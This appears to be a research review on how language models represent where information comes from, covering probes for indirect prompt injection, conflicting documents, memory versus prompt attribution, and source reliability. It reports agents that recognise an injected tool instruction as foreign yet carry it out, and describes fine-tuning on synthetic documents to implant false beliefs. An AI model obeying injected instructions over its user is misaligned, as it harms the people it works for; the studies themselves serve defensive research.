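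In chat models, the tokens that open the assistant's turn hold a lot of information about what came before. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained linear probes to detect whether an agent's latest tool result contained an injection. In the two models where they compared token positions, the probes worked best around these opening tokens. The information need not come from role tags, because probes on the base versions of the same two models reached AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945 when the researchers wrote the conversations as plain text without special chat tokens.

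### Five signals on the same attacks

Gupta and Tembey compared Attention Tracker, Dong and colleagues' probe and three other signals on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Each model received 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless controls, all formatted as a user message with a task followed by text labelled as external content. Both parts were in the user's turn, so role tags did not separate them. Another language model judged each response and found that Qwen followed the injected instruction in 800 cases and Gemma in 569.

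The five signals measure different things.

1. Attention Tracker measures how far attention at the last token has moved from the task to the outside text.
2. The exposure probe is Dong and colleagues' classifier, which learns from many-step agent runs and reads the residual stream just before the answer.
3. The role probe measures the Systemness of the outside text, that is, how strongly the model represents it as a system message.
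4. The presence probe, from a method called PIShield, also reads the residual stream just before the answer. It learns to separate prompts that contain an injection from clean ones.
5. The Jacobian lens translates internal activations into words that the model is inclined to use.

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic developed the Jacobian lens as a general tool. For each layer $\ell$, it estimates how a small change in the residual stream at token $t$ usually affects the final layer at that token and later ones:

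$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

The average is over many ordinary prompts. Multiplying a vector from layer $\ell$ by $J_\ell$ gives an estimate of its typical effect on the final layer. The model's output step can turn this estimate into a ranking of words. Gupta and Tembey trained a classifier on how prominently words such as "fake", "fraud" and "injection" appeared in these rankings. The classifier also used the first 20 tokens of the response, so unlike the other four signals, it can't give a warning before the model starts writing.

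The table gives the AUROC for separating each group of attacks from the harmless controls.

| Signal | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
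| Presence probe | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention, exposure and role scores were better at detecting successful attacks in both models, while the presence probe and the Jacobian lens were better at detecting failed ones. The Jacobian lens performed close to chance on successful attacks against Gemma.

Gupta and Tembey's explanation is that a model can follow an instruction without recognising it as foreign or suspicious, and vice versa. A blatant injection may be easy to recognise and refuse, whereas a subtle one may go largely unrecognised and still change the answer. The attention result is partly to be expected, since a model can't carry out an instruction without reading it. It is therefore weak evidence about whether the model recognised where the instruction came from.

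However, the successful and failed attacks were different texts, so some of the split may come from their wording or length. This is a particular concern for Gemma, because the researchers had strengthened 234 of its 569 successful attacks with the same kind of added text. They had done so for only 53 of Qwen's 800, and the gap for attention was just as large, so the added text is unlikely to be the main explanation for that gap.

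A concurrent study called BASIS, which Gupta and Tembey summarise, gives better evidence that an injection's presence and its influence are separate. Its probe for the presence of an injection perfectly separated attacks from harmless prompts. Among the attacks alone, the same score had an AUROC of only 0.707 for predicting whether the model would comply, while probes trained to predict compliance averaged 0.953.

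The exposure probe learned from labels for presence but still scored successful attacks higher, so the split isn't simply between signals of presence and signals of influence. The role probe is an exploratory adaptation. It measured Systemness in part of a user message, whereas Ye and colleagues' experiment with injected commands measured the Userness of text from a web page. Gupta and Tembey also adapted the other methods to their format, and warn that results from two fairly small models and one prompt format may not generalise.

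### Recognising an injection and still following it

Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just received an injection and their probe had flagged it. They used GPT-5.4 to assess whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the risk and whether its next action was safe. In 47.0% of the turns, the model recognised the risk in its reasoning but did not take a defensive action. In 30.9%, its reasoning did not mention the risk, and in 22.1% it recognised the risk and acted safely.

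These percentages come from the two hardest settings in the study and from Qwen3-8B, the most vulnerable of the eight models tested. The sample also includes only turns that the probe flagged, so it leaves out injections that the probe missed. But the 47.0% figure doesn't depend on interpreting a probe, because in those turns the model wrote that something was wrong.

Comparing models supports the same conclusion. The exposure probe had an AUROC of 0.976 in Qwen3-8B, where 24.1% of attacks succeeded, and 0.949 in GLM-5.2, where 0.4% did, so the much safer model did not have a more readable signal. GLM-5.2's resistance probably comes from how it uses the information, or from some other part of its training.

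Dong and colleagues also tried using the probe to prevent attacks. Whenever the probe detected an injection, they started the model's reasoning with a few sentences stating that the model had just seen untrusted tool content and must not carry out tasks from it. On difficult AgentDojo settings, this cut the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% in Qwen3-8B, and from 34.6% to zero in Qwen3.5-27B.

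The added sentences both name the source and tell the model not to obey it, so the experiment can't show which part mattered. It also doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction the probe reads. Adding the sentences at every turn, without the probe, worked almost as well against attacks on Qwen3-8B (3.6%). The probe's main benefit was that it interfered less with harmless tasks. The model completed 69.1% of them with the probe, compared with 54.3% when the sentences were always added.

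Some attacks succeeded even with the sentences in place. Dong and colleagues examined 108 such failures and found repeated cases in which the model generated a correct explanation that the injected task was not part of the user's request, then carried out the task anyway.

### What an injection probe may be reading

The exposure and presence probes are evidence of recognition only if they detect the injection itself rather than something that tends to accompany it, such as extra length.

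Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) demonstrated this problem in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads web pages as both images and text. Their probe detected malicious banners in screenshots with an AUROC of 0.998. When they replaced the banner's words with an equal number of gibberish characters, the AUROC was again 0.998, and the probe could not distinguish the malicious banners from the gibberish ones (0.489). It was somewhat better at distinguishing malicious banners from ones with harmless commands (0.718), so it may also have detected some meaning.

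For injections in the page's text, the probes reached only 0.705 and 0.771, while a classifier given four numbers about the step's position and the prompt's length scored 1.000. One of those numbers was the amount of text added to the clean version, which is zero for every clean example by definition, so the comparison is weaker evidence against the probes than it seems. Stronger evidence is that the probes tended to score harmless added text of similar length higher than the malicious text. The study used 80 recorded browsing sessions, 20 of them for testing, and Li and colleagues present it as a cautionary case.

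A probe can also learn to recognise which dataset an example came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets of harmless and malicious prompts, with the malicious ones including harmful requests as well as injections. Several datasets were entirely harmless or entirely malicious, so a probe could label their examples correctly just by identifying the dataset. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe's AUROC was 0.996 on new examples from the training datasets but 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. A separate classifier identified an example's dataset from the model's internal features 96.6% of the time.

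Fomin doesn't claim that dataset shortcuts cause the whole drop. Removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Performance on a new dataset was hard to predict. In one collection of injections, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the attacks, while the probe for Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

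Dong and colleagues respond to Li and colleagues. With few training examples, their probe also did much better on familiar settings than on new ones, which suggests it was using shortcuts, but the gap narrowed as they added examples. The scores above come from settings where the agent's tasks, its system prompt and the style of attack were all new to the probe. A probe for Qwen3-8B also reached 0.965 on two other benchmarks. Dataset identity is therefore unlikely to explain most of the result. But their main baseline was random directions, which are much easier to beat than a classifier that reads the text. In Gupta and Tembey's format, where the harmless controls had the same layout as the attacks, exposure probes trained on AgentDojo scored only 0.836 and 0.683 overall.

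These probes are also hard to use as evidence of source tracking, because the injected instructions all come from outside text and the controls contain no injection. A probe can therefore succeed by detecting a command that doesn't fit the task, even if the model has no record of who gave it. To rule this out, researchers would need prompts in which the same command sometimes comes from the user and sometimes from a tool, as in Edelman and colleagues' behavioural tests.

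Dong and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of what their probes detect. They inserted a two-option question at the start of the model's reasoning and checked whether the model's preference between the answers tracked the probe's score. Of 128 candidate descriptions, the best match in Qwen3-8B was "A tool output contains a directive about how I should respond", which mentions the source. "Prompt-injection risk is present" matched almost as well (0.571 against 0.613). In Gemma-4-31B, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3, the three models that attacks fooled least often, the best match described the injection's influence on what the model was going to do.

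## Which document, or which memory, an answer comes from

Outside text can also mislead a model without giving it instructions. Suppose a model learned in training that a shop opens at nine, then looks up the opening time and finds one web page that lists ten and another that lists eleven. Researchers who examine the model's activations could find a source stored with each time, including the two it doesn't use, or they could find only a sign of which source supplied the answer.

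### Two documents that disagree

Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, tested two small models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Gemma 3 1B, on questions that came with two conflicting documents. For example, one document dates Ireland's independence to 1922 and the other to 1985. Qwen could rarely answer from memory. Without the documents, it gave neither document's answer on 1,131 of 1,386 questions.

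The researchers recorded which document each reply agreed with. They then averaged Qwen's residual stream at layer 13 over the tokens that gave the answer. If $\mu_1$ is the mean of these vectors for replies that used document 1, and $\mu_2$ is the mean for replies that used document 2, the source-choice direction is

$$v = \frac{\mu_2 - \mu_1}{\lVert \mu_2 - \mu_1 \rVert}.$$

A reply's score is the dot product of its vector with $v$, so a high score suggests the answer came from document 2. On questions not used to find the direction, the score had an AUROC of 0.994.

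In the benchmark's original order, document 1 always has the true answer, so the direction could have separated true answers from false ones. Assefa and Cho therefore tested both document orders. The AUROC was 0.993 in the original order and 0.997 after the swap. A related score, based on individual neurons, averaged −1.3 for answers from the document placed first and +5.0 for answers from the one placed second. After the swap, these averages were −0.6 and +4.1. The signal therefore seems to represent the document's position, much like the ordering IDs in the lookback experiments, rather than whether the answer is true.

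The signal was clearest on the tokens of the answer, and much weaker at the end of the prompt and at the first token of the reply. This makes the near-perfect score less impressive, because once Qwen is writing "1922", anyone with the two documents could identify the source by searching them for that date. In a check on 30 questions, Qwen's layers began to favour one document's answer at a median of layer 4.5, while the neuron signal appeared at layer 11. Assefa and Cho conclude that the signal reflects a commitment to an answer, not the point at which the model first favours one.

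It is more than a passive trace, however, because steering along the direction changed the answers. At the end of the prompt and the start of the answer, the researchers replaced each residual stream vector $h$ with

$$h' = h + \delta\,\mathrm{RMS}(h)\,v,$$

where $\mathrm{RMS}(h)$ is the typical size of the numbers in $h$ and $\delta$ sets the strength. They used 100 questions, each in both orders. Without steering, 51.5% of the answers came from document 2. With $\delta = +3$, the share rose to 74.7% of the answers that clearly used one document, and with $\delta = -3$ it fell to 32.2%. Nearly all the changes went in the expected direction (41 against 1, and 35 against 1). A random direction left the share between 51.0% and 52.3%.

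Most answers still didn't change, so the direction only partly determines which document the model uses. The effect was much smaller in Gemma. The AUROC was 0.980, but steering switched the source in only 28 of 960 cases, compared with 2 for a random direction. The researchers steered Gemma far less strongly, so the two models' results are hard to compare.

About 156 feed-forward neurons in Qwen, mostly in layers 11 to 14, help produce this signal. Their combined contribution along $v$ identified the chosen document with an AUROC of 0.934, while random sets of neurons from the same layers averaged 0.536. The neurons' signal was also stronger when the documents contradicted each other than when they agreed or there was only one.

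These experiments find a record of which document the model used for its answer, but they don't test for a record of where the unused claim came from. The steering results suggest that Qwen can still access that claim, because switching its answer from 1985 to 1922 requires finding 1922 in the first document. It could do this with a source tag stored at the tokens of "1922", or its attention heads could look in the first document without using a tag. A probe for stored sources would have to read the activations at the tokens of both dates before the model chose between them, and identify the source of the claim it later rejected as well as the one it used.

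### Choosing a document and disclosing the conflict

A model that takes its answer from document 2 does not always mention that document 1 disagrees. Assefa and Cho gave Qwen 1,500 questions and asked it to point out any conflict. In 707 replies, the model gave one side's answer and did not mention the conflict. It mentioned the conflict but still leaned towards one document in 193 replies, and left the conflict unresolved after mentioning it in 336. The remaining replies were unclear or cut off.

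The researchers looked for a disclosure direction as before, by subtracting the average activations for one-sided replies from those for replies that mentioned the conflict. It was most readable at layer 17, at the last token before the reply. This makes sense because a reply that opens with "The documents contain conflicting dates" differs from a one-sided reply before either gives a date. The AUROC was 0.767, or 0.855 when only replies that left the conflict unresolved counted as disclosure. In Gemma, too, disclosure was most readable before the reply began and at a later layer than source choice.

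Steering along Qwen's disclosure direction had a moderate effect. On 109 questions where the model had failed to report the conflict as requested, the strongest steering along this direction alone made it report the conflict in 29 cases. Adding a second direction, which steered the model away from one-sided answers, raised this to 46, but 56 replies were still one-sided.

Assefa and Cho conclude that choosing a source and disclosing the conflict are separate internal states. The replies support this, since Qwen often did one without the other. The different layers and tokens are weaker evidence, because the two directions come from different prompts and labels. A stronger test would be to push along each direction and check whether the other behaviour stays the same. If the states are separate, software could detect when the source-choice signal is strong but the reply mentions no conflict,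 and warn the user that the answer is disputed.

### The prompt or the model's memory

When a document in the prompt disagrees with what a model learned in training, the model's answer can come from either source. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained probes to tell which source a model had used. They avoided conflicts in the probes' training data so that the probes wouldn't just learn how models resolve them.

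The researchers took names from Wikipedia passages and tested whether a model could supply each name without the passage. If it could, they removed every mention of the name, so that the model had to recall it. If it couldn't, they left the name in the passage and removed a different one. Each prompt ended with an unfinished sentence that called for the name. This gave 24,000 to 27,000 examples each for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

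The main probe was a linear classifier that read a weighted average of all the layers at the first token of the answer. Brink and colleagues report its macro-$F_1$, the average over the two classes of

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the probe's labels for that class that are right, and $R$ is the share of the class that the probe finds. The probe scored 0.91 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.68 for classifiers that saw only the text. At the last token of the name, it reached 0.94 to 0.96.

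A probe trained on this data could succeed without detecting the source of an answer. The model knew every remembered name and none of the names from the prompt, so the probe could detect familiarity instead. It could also detect whether the answer appeared in the passage. The researchers tested both possibilities on SQuAD, a set of questions with Wikipedia passages.

Familiarity can't be the whole explanation. When the model knew the answer and the passage also supplied it, the probe attributed 87.1% of the answers to the prompt. But nobody knows which source the model used in those cases, and a probe that only detected whether the answer was in the passage would also attribute them to the prompt. When the researchers put the right answer into an unrelated passage, the probe's score fell to 0.724, so it seems to rely partly on the answer's presence in the passage. A non-linear probe's score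 fell to 0.541, which is almost chance.

The probe also worked on new datasets. It was right for 92% to nearly 100% of ordinary SQuAD questions, where the model needed the passage, and for 96% to nearly 100% of WebQuestions, which have no passage. A probe that detected only whether a passage was present would do as well on these two sets. But when questions the model could answer from memory were paired with irrelevant passages, the probe still classified 92% of the answers as coming from memory.

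The hardest transfer test used prompts that stated a falsehood about something the model knew. The model could answer from the prompt or from memory, and its answer showed which it had used. The probe had a macro-$F_1$ of 0.77 to 0.81, better than an earlier probe trained on such conflicts (0.64 to 0.76) but well below its score on Wikipedia passages. So there is good evidence of a signal for the source of an answer, but the signal is less reliable when the sources conflict. The probe also gives only one label per answer. If the web page says ten and the model answers nine from memory, the probe doesn't show whether the model's activations still connect ten with the page.

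Unlike Brink and colleagues, other researchers have tried to change which source a model uses. Assefa and Cho report that Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2025) steered models towards the prompt or towards memory with sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into many simpler features. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) steered them by changing the output of attention heads. They argue that the same heads carry both kinds of knowledge. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports their finding that a head that favours the prompt can start to favour memory after a slight change in the conflict. These methods can control which source a model uses, but a direction or head that works for one conflict may not work for another.

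Models also seem to treat a claim differently depending on whether they read it in the prompt or learned it in training. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to make Llama 3.3 70B accept falsehoods, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. With a persuasive system prompt, the model used the false temperature in recipes and code, but often gave it up when challenged. After fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the falsehood as true, the model usually kept the belief under the same challenges. In probes of the model's internal representations, fine-tuned beliefs resembled real knowledge unless they contradicted basic facts about the world, while prompted beliefs did not resemble it.

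This difference could reflect how strongly the model accepts the claim rather than a record of where the claim came from. Fine-tuning can also narrow the difference. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that each began with a false fact in a special tag. New facts placed in the tag then came close to trained-in facts on some tests but not on others.

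### Training a model to cite its documents

A model's memory combines claims from many documents, and standard training doesn't require it to remember which document each claim came from. Researchers can sometimes trace an answer to its training data from outside the model, by measuring how much each document influenced the answer. In *Large Language Model Sourcing*, Pang, Wu and colleagues (2025) distinguish such methods from those that add identifiers to the data beforehand. Only methods of the second kind give the model identifiers it could remember.

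An early example is *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), in which Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues used TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. They generated 100,000 documents of facts about invented people, such as where Lora Johnston works, and gave each document an identifier. They trained the model on all the documents, then taught it to answer questions about half of them and cite the right identifier. Finally, they tested it on questions about the other half.

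Putting the identifier once at the start or end of each document gave poor results. When it was repeated after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and cited the right document for 47.3% of those answers. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that a single identifier becomes associated with the document as a whole rather than with each fact. An identifier at the end follows all the document's sentences, but each question is about only one of them.

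The identifiers contained the first three letters of people's surnames, so the model could have guessed them from the question. But when two questions concerned different people with the same surname, its ten best guesses for one hardly overlapped with its ten best for the other. With random eight-digit identifiers, it still cited the right document for 39.8% of correct answers. A random guess among 100,000 documents would almost never be right, so the model must have learned a link between individual facts and their documents.

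This is the clearest case here of a source stored with each claim, but the researchers had to train the model to do it, and the method had drawbacks. Repeating the identifiers increased the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The identifier could instead appear once, at the end of the document, if the model learned to recite the rest of the document before citing it. Another drawback was that documents with more facts were harder to cite. The data were artificial, but *Cite Pretrain* (2025) extends the approach to Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers, using their titles as identifiers.

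### Tags that proved reliable

A document's source could also affect how much a model learns from it, even if the model doesn't remember the source afterwards. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues found evidence of this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023). They gave famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Some training examples defined an alias, and others contained questions and answers about it, such as what xyz did. Each definition began with one of two random tags. The answers always matched the definitions that had one tag and never matched those that had the other.

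The researchers then trained the model, Pythia-2.8B, on definitions of new aliases, without questions. It learned more from definitions with the reliable tag, and answered questions about those aliases better. The effect was small but consistent. In one variation, where the reliable tag was right only 95% of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a particular definition fitted the answers. For reasons that remain unexplained, when asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did even better on definitions with a tag it had never seen.

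To test whether the model retained the tags, the researchers trained a probe on its activations during questions about the aliases. The probe could recover the tag when definitions began with the alias, but not when the order was tag, alias, name. The model learned more from definitions with the reliable tag in both cases, so the effect doesn't require the tag to be recoverable by the probe.

The difference probably arises because a model learns by predicting what comes next, so training rewards it for predicting the tag from "xyz" only if "xyz" comes before the tag. This could also partly explain why an identifier at the start of a document worked badly in source-aware training.

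The tag may therefore have its effect during learning. Before the model had seen the new definitions, the researchers calculated how training on each one would change the model's weights. For definitions with the reliable tag, these changes were closer to the ones that would help with the matching questions. But the failed probe is weak evidence that the model had forgotten the tags, because it also couldn't detect whether an alias had a definition at all, even though definitions clearly affected the model's answers. Whether a model weighs a source's reliability when it answers is a separate question.

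Even without source tags, models keep one trace of a claim's origin, which is roughly when they learned it. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six similar sets of facts, one after another. Probes could tell facts in the first set from facts in the last with over 90% accuracy, and they worked on people whose facts had not been used to train the probes. After the model trained for 30 more passes through all the data mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, against 50% for guessing. The signal also depended on how long the model had trained on a set, so it doesn't reflect timing alone. It could help separate an old claim from a newer one, but it doesn't identify who made either.

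### Documents marked as false or fictional

A label that marks a document as false or fictional describes the source of its claims. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model retains such labels when it is trained on the documents. They wrote documents for six invented claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and surrounded each document with warnings that the story was fabricated. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on the documents for each claim and asked it 50 questions, some of them indirect.

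Before training, the model's answers reflected the false claims 2.5% of the time. After training on the documents with warnings, they did so 88.6% of the time, almost as often as after training on the same documents without warnings (92.4%). Putting a warning before and after every sentence about the claim made little difference. When the documents with warnings were in the prompt instead of the training data, the model's answers reflected the claims only 15.3% of the time.

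So the model took the warnings into account when they were in its prompt, but training did not link them to the claim. When a document is in the prompt, attention heads can attend to the warning as the model answers. After training, the model has only what training stored in its weights. Mayne and colleagues think training favours solutions that represent the claim as true. They found that a model can learn to deny the claims, but that this solution is unstable under further training.

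Other labels failed too. In a smaller Qwen model, documents that called the claims fictional, or qualified them in other ways, raised belief from 12% to over 97%. *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, a news report on the work, adds that attributing the documents to an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website, did not prevent belief either.

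Rewording the claim itself worked much better. Documents with sentences like "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold" left belief at 0% and 7% for the two claims tested. The model only has to learn a different claim, with no separate label to keep attached to it. Naming the real winner in the warnings still left belief at 39.9%.

The researchers address the objection that models know Harry Potter isn't real despite training on a lot of text about him. They reply that many other documents describe him as a character in books and films, so a model can learn this as an ordinary fact without remembering a label on the story. Informal experiments by gabeorosan, a LessWrong user, suggest that familiar kinds of label may also work better. Attributing a document to a known fiction author, or quoting a credible expert who called it false, reduced belief significantly, while a plain denial had little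 effect.

Models may also treat a claim as fiction because it sounds like fiction. A member of the team trained Kimi K2.5 on documents about an earthquake that destroyed San Francisco in 2023. In its reasoning, the model often recalled the earthquake but dismissed it as fiction, for example as the plot of the 2015 film *San Andreas*, although the documents contained no obvious mention of fiction.

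A model could retain a warning but fail to use it, so high belief rates don't prove that the labels leave no trace. Mayne and colleagues saw hints of this in rough early tests on retracted scientific papers. In some cases, a model repeated a paper's conclusions when asked about the subject, but said the paper had been retracted when asked about the paper itself. These cases are inconclusive because the training data may have included copies from before the retraction, as well as articles about the retraction. A cleaner test would be to train a model on invented documents, half of them with warnings, and then probe for the warnings while the model answers questions about the claims.

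## Whether models use what they know about a source

A model can have accurate information about a source's reliability and still not use it. Suppose two web pages disagree about when a shop opens. According to the prompt, one page was right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four. A model may correctly name the page with the better record when asked, but not use that record when choosing between the opening times. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models for this gap with 500 fictional scenarios.

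### Swapping two track records

In each scenario, two observers give conflicting reports, for example about where an item is. One observer supports answer A and the other supports answer B. In the first version, A's observer was right in seven of eight earlier reports and B's observer in four of eight. The second version swaps these records and changes nothing else. In separate conversations, the model says which observer has the better record and which answer it supports. The effect of the swap is

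$$\Delta = P(\text{chooses B} \mid \text{B's observer has the better record}) - P(\text{chooses B} \mid \text{A's observer has the better record}).$$

The effect is zero for a model that ignores the records and 100 percentage points for one that always follows the better record. These are the results for seven of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records (points) |
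|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |

Qwen3.8-27B almost always identified which observer had the better record, but swapping the records did not change how often it chose each answer. GPT-6 Sol changed its answer every time the records were swapped. Occasional mistakes about the records can't explain the low scores, because the effect of the swap on Qwen3.5-27B was still only 0.7 points in the scenarios where it had identified the better observer in both versions.

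Zhang and colleagues don't count either answer as correct, because nothing in the scenario settles the dispute. Ignoring the records is hard to defend, though. If only two answers are possible, the observers make mistakes independently, and we take the records at face value, the odds in favour of the better observer's answer are

$$\frac{0.875 \times 0.5}{0.125 \times 0.5} = 7 \text{ to } 1.$$

The other observer is right half the time, which is no better than chance. Because there are only eight reports, the true odds are less certain than this, but the same answer is still more likely.

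The models' knowledge of the records was also less precise than the table suggests. When both observers had the same record, Qwen3.5-27B never identified the records as equal, whereas Grok 4.3 always did. In a related test, Qwen3.5-27B got both observers' exact scores right only 54.5% of the time.

The researchers then added text to the prompts of three Qwen models to see whether it would make them use the records. Plainly restating the relevant facts raised the effect of the swap from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 in Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the same facts by source made little further difference. Adding a general principle for weighing evidence raised the effect to about 65 points in both models.

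None of this text contained new evidence, so the two models could have used the records from the start. The principle helped partly because the models follow instructions, but the restatement also helped, and it gave no instructions. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect never exceeded 0.6 points, though the principle did make that model more sensitive to whether two reports came from separate observations.

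### Independent evidence and repetition

Ten people repeating the same rumour provide only one piece of evidence. Zhang and colleagues use the term evidence lineage for the path from an original observation to the report the model reads. In one test, two messengers pass on reports that come either from a single observation or from two separate ones. Switching from one observation to two changed GPT-5.4's choices by 75.0 points, Qwen3.5-27B's by 58.7, GPT-6 Sol's by 42.3 and Claude Opus 4.7's by 27.0. Qwen3.5-27B was therefore among the models most sensitive to lineage, even though it ignored track records.

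A second test varied lineage, track record and the quality of the evidence together. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 reacted most to lineage, with effects of 70.2 and 55.0 points, while the effect for GPT-6 Sol was only 0.7 points. This small effect is weak evidence of how sensitive GPT-6 Sol is to lineage, because track record alone changed its choices by 94.3 points, leaving at most 5.7 points for the average effect of any other factor.

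Repeating a single report changed the choices of most models by less than 5 points. The main exceptions were Claude Opus 4.7, which supported the repeated report 17.3 points more often, and GPT-6 Sol, which supported it 23.0 points less often.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found a much stronger effect of repetition. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables with different values for the same fact about a fictional person, building or organisation, such as a person's date of birth, and had the models choose between the values. The researchers compared the probability of each answer with and without a named source above each table, and presented the tables in both orders. The sources were fictional too, so the models could not rely on the reputation of a real newspaper or agency.

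Overall, the models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Similar social cues also affect whose instructions some models follow, though less consistently.

Repetition overturned this ranking. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's table, with an average shift of 30.0 points. When two different users each had a copy of the table, the shift was 33.9 points. But when a single table listed both users as its sources, the shift was only 6.2 points, and the models still favoured the government. The models therefore responded mainly to the amount of repeated text, even though a second copy of the same user's table adds no support and a second user does, at least if the two users didn't copy from each other.

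The two studies used different models and materials, so it is hard to say why they disagree about repetition. The scenarios in the other study describe how each report reached the reader, while Schuster and colleagues repeated whole tables word for word. They also measured answer probabilities, which can change even when the chosen answer does not. In Gemma-3-4B, the only model for which they give the exact figure, the original preference for the government over social media was only 3.4 points, which is weak enough to reverse easily.

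Telling models to assess each source's credibility and disregard repetition reduced the problem but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer with and without a repeated table, using only newspapers and named individuals as sources. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points in conflicts between governments and social media users, which were not in the training data.

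They also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. The answers usually favored the same source as the models' choices between tables, but in 38 of 195 comparisons, a model significantly preferred one source when asked and the other when choosing.

### The reputation of real news outlets

Models can draw on what they learned in training about real news outlets. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compared three models' ratings of news sites with those of NewsGuard, a company that assesses the sites' reliability. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it considered unreliable.

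A model that recognises an unreliable outlet won't necessarily discount what it reports. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues tested this in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), using 13 models, the newest being GPT-5, in nearly 670,000 trials. They asked a question with a numerical answer, told the model that a named news outlet gave a certain figure, and asked again. The figure was either correct or a half, a third, twice or three times the true value. The 132 outlets varied separately in reliability and popularity.

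A model that takes reliability into account should change its answer more when the figure comes from a reliable outlet. The researchers measured this as the rank correlation between the size of the change and the outlet's reliability. The models performed close to chance. Popularity influenced them about twice as much as reliability, although both effects were small. Larger and newer models were better at moving towards true figures and away from false ones, but no better at favouring reliable outlets.

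One objection is that four of the five possible figures are false. A well-informed model should reject a figure three times too high no matter who reports it, so its answers would seem not to depend on the source. This is probably not the main explanation, because the models changed their answers about as much whether the outlet's figure was closer to the truth than their own or further from it.

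Two differences between the studies may explain why these results seem to conflict with the consistent ranking that Schuster and colleagues found. Names alone distinguish a government agency from an anonymous user, whereas telling a reliable newspaper from an unreliable one requires specific knowledge. The tasks also differ, since in one the models choose between two documents and in the other they may change their answer after a single report. The studies agree about popularity, as all of Schuster and colleagues' models tended to side with newspapers that had a larger circulation and users who had more followers.

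Ashkinaze and colleagues found that simple instructions, such as telling the model to rate the outlet's reliability before answering again, improved some aspects of its judgment. In a survey of 299 American users of language models, most agreed that a model should give more weight to reliable sources and said they would trust and use a model less if it did not.

### Hearsay and other ways of wording a claim

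A claim's wording can also indicate how well the speaker knows it. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested the difference between learning something and hearing that someone said it. For 240 pairs of a situation and a conclusion, models estimated the conclusion's probability before and after reading a new sentence that made it more or less likely. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but a water-splashing festival nearby makes that conclusion less likely. The new sentence began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

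Each of the 15 set-ups was a model with particular settings. When the new information was something the model had "learned", the estimates moved an average of 16.1 to 28.9 points in the expected direction. In 13 set-ups, the movement was 2.0 to 8.9 points smaller when "someone said" it. The other two, which used gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B, showed no clear difference.

Most of the models therefore discount hearsay, but usually not by much. We can't tell whether the discount is too small, because the data specify only which way each sentence should move the estimate. In seven of the set-ups, hearsay also made the estimates move in the wrong direction more often. This could be a sign of distrust, but each situation is a photo caption, so a model might instead take "Someone said that" to mean that a person in the picture said it.

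In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) compared 19 ways to express a false claim, such as that London is the capital of France. They tested 18 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters and analysed the 16 that knew enough of the real facts. They counted a model as persuaded only if it answered yes to a question about the false answer and no to a separate question about the true one.

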